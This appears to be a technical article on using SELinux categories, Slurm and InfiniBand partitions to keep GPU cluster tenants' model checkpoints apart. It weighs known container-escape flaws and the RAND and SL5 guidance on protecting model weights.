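NVIDIA has published a policy module for GPU containers that adds a process type called `nvidia_container_t`. Gray's post for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and 8 shows how to use it:

1. The administrator installs the module on the host.
2. Two `restorecon` commands reset the labels of the driver files and of everything in `/dev`.
3. The user starts the container with `label=type:nvidia_container_t`. The same command also drops all of root's special capabilities and stops the process from gaining new ones.

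Gray then trains a small PyTorch model to recognise handwritten digits. The training script is on a volume mounted with `:Z`, which gives the volume the container's own categories. The model should reach about 99% accuracy after three passes through the data, which shows that GPU training can work with an SELinux label.

The example uses only one container, so it does not test whether `nvidia_container_t` keeps two containers apart. That depends on whether the type has the attribute `mcs_constrained_type`. The command `seinfo -a mcs_constrained_type -x` lists all types that have it. The module dates from the time of CUDA 10.2, an old version of NVIDIA's programming platform, so a current driver may need permissions that the module does not grant.

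Before these switches existed, some administrators relabelled the device files. Chaudhari (2019), in *unable to access GPU inside the pod*, reported that pods on OpenShift 3.11 could not use a server's NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The workaround was to give `/dev/nvidia*` the type `container_file_t`, which every container may use. The system recreates `/dev` at each boot, so the administrator had to make the new labels permanent.

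Relabelling a GPU's device file could in principle reserve the GPU for one tenant. If `/dev/nvidia0` had the type `container_file_t` and the level `s0:c25,c20`, the kernel would deny access to containers without both categories. Shared devices such as `/dev/nvidiactl` would have to stay at plain `s0`, or everyone else would lose access to them, as happened with `/dev/iommu` when libvirt gave it one guest's categories.

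Another suggestion in the Fedora thread was to switch the whole machine to permissive mode, record every denial and use `audit2allow` to turn the denials into rules. This removes SELinux's protection from every container during the recording. The resulting rules also allow whatever the program tried to do, so the administrator needs to read them before installing them.

### RamaLama's default

Walsh, who wrote the container policy, also helps develop RamaLama, which runs AI models in Podman or Docker containers. But RamaLama's configuration manual lists SELinux separation of containers as off by default (`selinux=false`).

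The manual gives no reason. Walsh's *How RamaLama runs AI models in isolation by default*, a February 2025 article for Red Hat, does not mention SELinux. It lists these protections instead:

- The container is normally rootless and has none of root's special capabilities.
- Its processes cannot gain new privileges.
- It can read the model but not change it.
- `ramalama run` gives it no network connection.
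- The container engine deletes the container when the program ends.

GPU access is the most likely reason for RamaLama's default. RamaLama supports GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and two other makers, and the standard policy blocks access to some of their devices. The model files are a less likely reason, because openSUSE's policy already gives RamaLama's model directory a type that containers can read.

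Turning SELinux off is a smaller risk on one person's laptop than on a shared server. If a malicious model file exploits a bug in the program that loads it, the attacker's code still runs in a container without a network connection. To steal the user's files, the attacker would have to escape from the container and find a way to send the data out. If the code escapes, SELinux will not stop it from reading the user's private keys. `ramalama serve` needs a network connection to offer a model to other programs, so its users cannot rely on the network restriction as much.

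Many users could probably set `selinux=true` without losing access to their GPU. On Linux, RamaLama normally uses the Vulkan graphics interface for AMD and Intel GPUs. Vulkan needs the devices in `/dev/dri`, which the newer policy allows. NVIDIA users would first have to turn on `container_use_xserver_devices`.

### CVE-2024-0132

In 2024, the security company Wiz found a flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit that let a malicious image access the host's file system. The toolkit checked a path in the container before using it, but an attacker could change where the path led between the two steps, making the toolkit mount part of the host's file system into the container. Version 1.16.2 fixed the flaw, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that version recommend its "critical security updates" to all users.

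The result resembles the runc flaw of January 2024. A label on the GPU container should limit the damage in the same way, because the attacker's own process has to open the host's files. A GPU container run with `label=disable` would not have this protection.

This flaw affected the toolkit's older method, which was the default at the time and which many Docker users relied on. Their containers often ran without labels too, because Docker doesn't apply them by default. The flaw did not affect CDI, so containers started exactly as NVIDIA's Podman page recommends were not exposed to it.

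Labels are less useful if the attacker takes over the hook. In CVE-2025-23266, from July 2025, an image could set an environment variable that made a start-up hook load the attacker's library and run it on the host. The hook normally has the runtime's SELinux rights, so a label on the container would not have stopped the attack. NVIDIA now lets administrators disable individual hooks, but warns in its documentation that disabling the wrong one can let graphics programs use GPUs that the container did not request.

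### Data in GPU memory has no label

When a program loads a checkpoint onto a GPU, SELinux checks some of the steps:

1. The program opens the checkpoint file, and the kernel compares the file's label with the program's.
2. The program reads the model's weights into its own memory.
3. It opens the GPU's device files, and the kernel checks their labels.
4. It sends commands to the driver, which copies the weights into GPU memory.

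SELinux also checks whether the program may send commands to the device. In a log from Red Hat, SELinux denied a monitoring program permission to send command `0x46d2` to `/dev/nvidiactl`. SELinux can check the command's number, but not the GPU memory addresses that the program passes with it. Weights copied to GPU memory have no type or categories for SELinux to compare.

If two containers share a GPU, both need access to its device file, and SELinux cannot separate their data in the GPU's memory. The driver has to do this by giving each program its own view of the memory and clearing old data before another program can use the space. Allowing a container to use a GPU gives it access to the driver's code. That code runs in the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits a serious bug in it may also be able to bypass SELinux.

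Some NVIDIA GPUs offer stronger separation through Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides one GPU into hardware partitions, each with its own memory. A user can give a container a single partition. For example, `--device nvidia.com/gpu=1:0` selects the first partition of GPU 1. The administrator must keep tenants from accessing the tools for changing partitions. With version 1.20.1 of the toolkit, a container can request the device files for creating and deleting partitions, but using them also requires the powerful capability `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`.

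That version can also limit how much GPU memory a container uses. This stops one job from taking all the memory, but it does not control whose data a job can read.

The toolkit normally controls which GPUs a container gets. Version 1.18.2 fixed a bug that gave a container every GPU when its settings requested none. SELinux would not have blocked this access on a host where the administrator had allowed containers to use NVIDIA devices, because all the device files have the same type and no categories.

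On some large systems, NVIDIA's IMEX service lets programs on different nodes use each other's GPU memory. An administrator separates users by giving them different channels. SELinux could check access to each channel's device file, but the data sent through the channel has no label.

An administrator can also give a whole GPU to a virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver then runs in the guest's kernel, so a bug in it does not directly give an attacker control of the host's kernel. The container policy lets Kata's virtual machines, which run as `container_kvm_t`, use VFIO, the kernel's interface for giving a physical device to a guest. SELinux on the host can still control which QEMU process opens the device, but not how programs inside the guest share the GPU's memory.

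## Two tenants' checkpoints on one GPU cluster

OpenShift gives each namespace a fixed pair of categories, and a GPU cluster could do the same for each tenant. The administrator would label all of a tenant's processes and checkpoints with that tenant's pair. The tenants, cluster and label numbers in the example below are invented, and the outcomes are inferred from SELinux's rules and the usual defaults, not tested.

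### The cluster and its labels

Tenant A owns a language model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 GB, which A stores as 28 files of 5 GB. The master copy is on a shared file system that every node can mount. Loading the model over the network for every job would be slow, so the nodes also keep copies on their local disks.

Node 1 has eight GPUs. A's job uses four of them to answer users' requests, and tenant B's jobs use the other four. Node 2 runs only B's jobs. The administrator assigns these labels:

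| Object | Type and level |
|---|---|
| A's jobs | `container_t:s0:c101,c102` |
| A's checkpoint and every cached copy | `container_file_t:s0:c101,c102` |
| B's jobs | `container_t:s0:c201,c202` |
| B's files | `container_file_t:s0:c201,c202` |

Neither tenant's processes dominate the other's files.

The cache is the easiest place to make a mistake. If A's own job copies the checkpoint to the local disk, the new files get A's categories. But if a service running as root at plain `s0` copies checkpoints for all tenants, the files it creates in an ordinary container directory will normally be labelled `container_file_t:s0`, which every container dominates. The service therefore has to set A's level on the directory before copying, and on each file as it creates it.

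These are the ways somebody could get at A's checkpoint:

| Route | Do categories deny it? | What else has to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An escaped process of B on node 1 | Yes, if B's container has its label and the kernel is intact | Security fixes for the kernel and runtime |
| B's job on node 2, using the same storage | Only in some configurations | Separate storage credentials for each tenant |
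| A user of B who requests A's level | No, they grant access | A check in the scheduler |
| A privileged monitoring agent | No | A restricted type for the agent |
| B reading weights that A put in a container image | No | Keeping weights out of images |
| A's own job sending the files out | No | Limits on outgoing traffic |
| An administrator | No | Encryption, approval by two people and protected hardware |

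### B's processes on the shared node

Suppose B's job escapes through a flaw like the January 2024 runc vulnerability and finds A's cached files on node 1. The process has neither c101 nor c102, so the kernel refuses to open the files, even if the process runs as root and has the full path. Of the seven routes, this is the only one that categories reliably block.

SELinux categories keep tenant B out of tenant A's checkpoints only if B's container has a label, which many GPU containers do not, and B cannot control the kernel or runc. Copy Fail could let B get around the categories by using an image layer that both tenants share to run its own code with A's categories.

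B might also try to reach the cache without escaping its container, by requesting a `hostPath` volume, which mounts a directory from the node into a pod. Kubernetes does not request relabeling for these volumes, so A's files would keep their categories and the kernel would deny B's pod access to them. If the cache were on a volume for which Kubernetes does request relabeling, the runtime would give the files B's categories and B's pod could access them. A plain local directory is therefore safer in this respect, although tenants should not be able to request `hostPath` volumes at all.

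The categories also protect the cache after A's job has finished, so B's next job cannot open any cached files left on the disk. This depends on the administrator not giving A's category pair to another tenant while any copy remains.

### The same storage from node 2

A label on the shared file system protects tenant A's checkpoints only if node 2 uses it. The node may ignore stored labels, apply one label to the whole mount or have SELinux switched off. Kubernetes' built-in NFS driver has no SELinux support, so for those volumes Kubernetes doesn't set a mount label or have the runtime relabel the files.

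The storage server therefore has to refuse B's requests for A's directory. This is simple for node 2, because the server can deny the whole machine access to that directory. Node 1 is harder because both tenants' requests come from it. The server needs a separate credential for each tenant, such as a Kerberos identity, to determine which tenant's files a request may access.

Categories can help protect those credentials. If A's storage key is in a file with A's level, an escaped process of B cannot read the key and use it from node 2. If the file is at plain `s0`, the process could read the key and bypass the labels on the checkpoint.

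### Slurm lets the user choose a label

Many GPU clusters use Slurm, a job scheduler common on supercomputers, with or without Kubernetes. Version 21.08 added the ability to start jobs with a chosen SELinux label. Slurm's SELinux documentation, last updated in September 2023, calls this feature a technology preview. The feature is off by default, and an administrator has to compile Slurm with `--enable-selinux` to use it.

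By default, Slurm's job submission commands send the label of the user's current session, but the user can replace it with `--context`. Slurm cannot securely verify the label because MUNGE, the program it uses to identify users, does not transmit labels. Each site therefore has to write a script that checks the request on Slurm's central server. Without one, Slurm does not set a label for the job.

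The sample script in the documentation would not keep A and B apart. It splits the requested label at the colons and checks that the SELinux user is `unconfined_u` and the role is `unconfined_r`. It does not check the type or the level. A user of B could therefore request

`unconfined_u:unconfined_r:slurm_t:s0:c101,c102`

and the script would accept it. Jobs that request no label all get `slurm_t:s0`, which has no categories. The sample shows how to write a script, and a site that copied it unchanged would have labels without any separation between tenants.

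A safer script would ignore the requested label and set the level itself, using the numeric ID that Slurm passes it to look up the submitting user's tenant. The job must also run as a type whose categories the policy checks. In a test in the documentation, an ordinary job ran as `unconfined_t` with every category, and the standard policy does not check that type's categories.

Two other gaps could let users avoid the job's label or make mistakes hard to trace:

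- Some sites let users log in to a node over SSH while their job is running there. Slurm's documentation warns that the session may not have the job's label.
- Slurm's accounting does not record labels. A site that wants to know later which label a job had must have its script copy the label into a comment field.

IBM's cluster manager, Spectrum Conductor, normally starts processes as `unconfined_t`, but an administrator can make it use the default label of the user who owns the process. This avoids relying on a label in the job request. The site still has to give each user the right categories on every host and make the category rule apply to ordinary users' processes.

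### The monitoring agent and the administrator

Each node in a cluster usually runs a monitoring agent that reports the temperature, memory use and errors of its GPUs. If the administrator runs this agent as a privileged container, it can read both tenants' checkpoints, and an attacker who takes over the agent on all nodes could collect every cached model in the cluster.

The agent does not need that access. It could run as an ordinary container at `container_t:s0`, with permission to use the GPU devices. Because it has no categories, it could not open any file with a tenant's level. If it also needs information that `container_t` may not read, the administrator can write a separate type that allows reading that information without allowing access to `container_file_t`.

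An administrator with full control of the node is harder to restrict, because on most SELinux systems they can relabel the files, start a container at tenant A's level or switch off enforcement.

A could encrypt the checkpoint with a key that the cluster's administrators do not have. This protects the copies on storage and on local disks. But A's job has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an administrator with control of the kernel could then read them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the job in memory that the hardware protects from the rest of the machine.

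*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for the most sensitive models, goes further by requiring GPUs and other AI accelerators to block the host from reading their memory, whatever software the host runs. Current products do not fully meet this requirement. According to the draft, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a protected environment in the host's processor, and vendors do not claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks.

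The draft also requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. A and the provider could meet this requirement for A's checkpoint by splitting the decryption key between them, so that neither could copy the weights alone.

### Copies that A makes itself

A might build the checkpoint into a container image, which is convenient to deliver to many nodes. The runtime stores image layers at plain `s0`, so a process that escaped from one of B's containers could read all 140 GB. B could also get the weights without an escape, by starting a container from A's image on a node that already has the image and does not check B's credentials for it. If A has to deliver the weights this way, it should encrypt them first.

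Categories don't prevent theft through A's own job. The job needs to read the checkpoint, and MCS has no rule against writing the data somewhere less restricted. If an attacker takes over the job through a flaw in the program that serves the model, they can copy the whole checkpoint out over a 10-gigabit connection in less than two minutes.

A limit on outgoing data is more useful here. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of a server that can send only 400 KB per hour. At that rate, copying A's checkpoint would take about 40 years. RAND warns that a thief may need to copy only four bits of each parameter to get a model that works fairly well. That would reduce A's checkpoint to 35 GB and the copying time to about 10 years.

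The limit has to scale with the model's size. RAND suggests allowing researchers to extract less than 1% of the weights' size per year, and its example assumes a model of a terabyte or more. For A's 140 GB, 1% per year is about 160 KB per hour, or 40 KB if one counts four bits per parameter. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits very effective, while others thought they would not work and would seriously disrupt legitimate use.

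A fixed cap on outgoing data would considerably disrupt work on a rented cluster. Tenant A owns the model and may want to move it to another provider, which requires sending out all 140 GB. The cluster would need a separate route for approved copies, similar to RAND's rule that several people must approve each full copy. A service that answers questions in text may send little enough data to stay under the cap, but a training job that uploads a checkpoint every few hours cannot.

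### Giving each tenant whole nodes

If B never ran on node 1, none of its jobs could escape confinement there. Slurm can arrange this with a plugin that is also called MCS but does not use SELinux. The plugin is meant to keep jobs from different groups of users off the same node and to hide the groups' jobs from each other. *MCS Plugin* (Roy, 2016), presented for the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, explains that the name comes from SELinux.

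The plugin gives each job a label, such as the name of the account that pays for it. A node takes the label of the job running there and accepts other jobs only if they have the same one. SchedMD's *Multi-Category Security (MCS) Guide*, from Slurm's developer, gives this configuration:

```
MCSPlugin=mcs/account
MCSParameters=enforced,select,privatedata
```

In Slurm, the `enforced` option gives every job a label, and `select` always keeps jobs with different labels on separate nodes. When `privatedata` and Slurm's general privacy setting are both on, users see only jobs whose labels they can access. The `mcs/label` plugin accepts any text as a label, so a site needs its own script to control who can use each one.

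Roy wanted the plugin because the existing ways to reserve nodes wasted resources. Suppose three of A's users each need two GPUs. If each job reserves a whole node, 18 of the 24 GPUs on those nodes are idle. With the plugin, the jobs can share one node and leave two GPUs idle, although B cannot use those two. The settings above also stop an urgent job from displacing another tenant's job.

Slurm's labels control where jobs run and have no effect on files. After tenant A's last job on a node ends, tenant B's jobs can start there and may find A's cached checkpoint. The site has to erase the cache between tenants or protect it in another way, such as with SELinux categories. Whole-node allocation therefore makes categories less important, but they can still be useful.

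It is less clear how often cloud customers share machines. RAND wrote in 2024 that cloud providers commonly put several organisations on one device, and recommended against this for valuable weights. RAND was describing cloud machines in general and gave no figure for GPU nodes.

Categories are more likely to be useful for running models, or for small experiments, than for training large models, which leaves little room for other tenants on a node. Suppose that each node has eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. A common method of training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and the data used to update them, so training A's model would take 1.12 TB, or at least 14 GPUs. That nearly fills two nodes before counting the memory for intermediate results. Running the finished model needs at least two GPUs for the weights, which leaves room for other tenants on the same node.

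Some providers instead put each customer in a virtual machine and attach GPUs to it. If they use libvirt on SELinux hosts, sVirt can label the local disks without any work by the customer.

### InfiniBand partitions

Training jobs on several nodes exchange weights and other data over a fast network, often InfiniBand. The network cards can read and write a program's memory directly. Jurgens (2017) pointed out in *[PATCH v7 0/9] SELinux support for Infiniband RDMA* that this traffic bypasses the kernel, so SELinux cannot check each message.

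InfiniBand separates groups of machines with partitions. Each partition has a number called a partition key, and a program's connection can exchange only messages with the right key. According to a presentation from the OpenFabrics Alliance (2016), a central program called the subnet manager decides which ports belong to which partitions, and the hardware enforces those assignments. A connection must join one partition before it can carry any data.

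Jurgens added the SELinux check at that point. The administrator labels a partition key, and the kernel compares that label with the label of any process that tries to use the partition. Red Hat introduced the feature and the command `semanage ibpkey` in April 2018, according to Red Hat Bugzilla. Administrators use `semanage ibendport` to label the ports that programs use to manage the network.

In the example, the two controls would protect different nodes. Node 2 runs only B's jobs, so the subnet manager can leave its port out of A's partition, and the hardware will block node 2 from using that partition. Node 1 has to belong to both partitions, but SELinux can stop B's processes there from using A's partition.

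A partition key's label can include categories. *Infiniband Statements*, part of a reference for SELinux's policy language, has an example that labels a range of keys with the sensitivity `s3` and two categories. But the categories have an effect only if the installed policy has a rule that compares them for partition keys. An administrator should check for such a rule and, if there is none, give each tenant's partition and jobs their own types.

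Once a process joins the partition, SELinux does not inspect what it sends. A's job could still send the checkpoint to any other machine in A's partition, including one an attacker controls.

### Published guidance on protecting weights

RAND's report describes five security levels for AI developers. The first is for amateur attackers and the fifth for the most important operations of the most capable states. None of its detailed measures for the first four levels mentions SELinux or mandatory labels. Several of them would nevertheless rule out the cluster in the example:

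| RAND level | Measure | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Weights must not become an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system | A's cached copies would need the same controls as the master copy |
| 3 | Machines with weights must not be shared with other organisations | A and B could not share node 1 |
| 3 | Authorised users must not be able to read the weights directly | A's job could not simply open the files |
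| 4 | Hardware must limit the output of every connection | A's job could not send the checkpoint out quickly |

The third-level rule against direct reading differs most from what categories do. SELinux either lets a process open a checkpoint or refuses, and a process that can read the file can also copy it. RAND instead recommends a small, carefully reviewed program that holds the weights and returns only results. A researcher could send it text, or certain intermediate values for further training, without access to the files.

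RAND also calls for independent layers of security, two at the third level and four at the fourth, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. Under this definition, categories would not count as a separate layer from the container, because one kernel flaw can defeat both. They are still worth having, because they could still hold if an attacker exploited a flaw in the runtime.

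At the fourth level, RAND names Bottlerocket as an example of an operating system that offers attackers fewer ways in. A developer who used it would also get mandatory labels, although RAND does not name it for that reason.

Later guidance from RAND recommends encrypting weights and limiting access by role and privilege. An administrator could use categories to enforce part of such a rule on a node, but someone would still have to decide who should have access.

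The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues builds on RAND's fifth security level, which is meant to defend against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. Protected models stay in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that run only approved and signed code. The draft requires accelerators to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host. SELinux cannot help in that case because it is part of the host's kernel.

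The draft does not require SELinux or any other system of mandatory labels. It covers only measures that take years to prepare and says that most controls from existing high-security standards will apply too. Some of those controls may lead a site to enforce SELinux, but enforcing it would not by itself give each tenant its own categories.

Under one arrangement in the draft, AI models that do research may write and run experiments outside the enclaves, in confined physical or virtual machines. If the virtual machines run under libvirt, sVirt's labels would make it harder for an experiment that escaped its virtual machine to read another experiment's disk.

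NIST (2026), the US standards agency, is drafting security controls for AI systems that cover training, deployment and maintenance. In its outline for predictive AI, NIST assumes that an organisation has already implemented its standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. A site could add tenant labels to this general server security.

Neither RAND's description of its first four security levels nor the SL5 draft reports an AI developer or GPU cloud using categories to separate checkpoints. The closest documented design is Buisson's 2016 plan for cancer genome data on Lustre, which gave each research team's output its own category.

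### When the labels are worth using

Tenant categories are most worth using on a cluster that already runs SELinux and puts several tenants on one node. The kernel feature is free, the checkpoint needs only a few label changes, and an escaped process loses its easiest route to another tenant's files. Categories also catch mistakes, such as a script that mounts the wrong tenant's cache. The kernel normally logs the denial with both labels, so the administrator can see which tenant's process tried to open which tenant's file.

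Most of that benefit disappears on a cluster that gives each tenant whole nodes and its own storage credentials. Categories would mainly protect leftover caches and separate one tenant's projects from each other. The administrator would still have to maintain labels, scripts and device rules on every node, and a mistake could stop an expensive training job from reading its own checkpoint. Erasing local disks between tenants may be simpler.

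Categories do not justify putting two tenants who may attack each other on one kernel. If B is a stranger and A's model is worth stealing, separate nodes are better, or at least separate virtual machines. Categories are a sensible addition for teams in one company, or for customers whose main risk is an outsider breaking into one of their jobs.

### Conditions for a working deployment

A cluster that relies on tenant categories has to meet all of these conditions:

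1. One register assigns the levels for the whole cluster. Every tenant gets the same number of categories, and container runtimes do not draw random pairs from the same range. The administrator does not reuse a former tenant's level until every copy of that tenant's files is gone.
2. The scheduler sets each job's level from the user's verified identity and ignores or rejects any other level. The same check covers the SELinux type, every container in a pod and any SSH session on the node.
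3. Every tenant's processes have a type that the category rule constrains. GPU containers get permission to use their devices without `label=disable`.
4. Every copy of a checkpoint has its owner's level, including caches and temporary files. Nobody puts unencrypted weights in a container image.
5. Every node that can reach the storage enforces the policy. The storage server also gives each tenant separate credentials and refuses requests for other tenants' directories.
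6. Tenants cannot start privileged containers. Monitoring and caching services have only the access they need.
7. Tenants do not share a GPU's memory unless the hardware divides it between them. The operator installs fixes for the kernel, the container runtime and the GPU driver quickly.
8. Other controls cover theft by a tenant's own job or by an administrator. These include limits on outgoing data, encryption and approval by more than one person.
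9. The administrator tests the categories separately from the other protections. A container at B's level, with A's cache mounted and not relabelled, should fail to read the checkpoint. An otherwise identical container at A's level should succeed. If both fail, file permissions or type enforcement may be blocking access, and the test has not shown that the categories work. The administrator should repeat it on each kind of node and after every upgrade.
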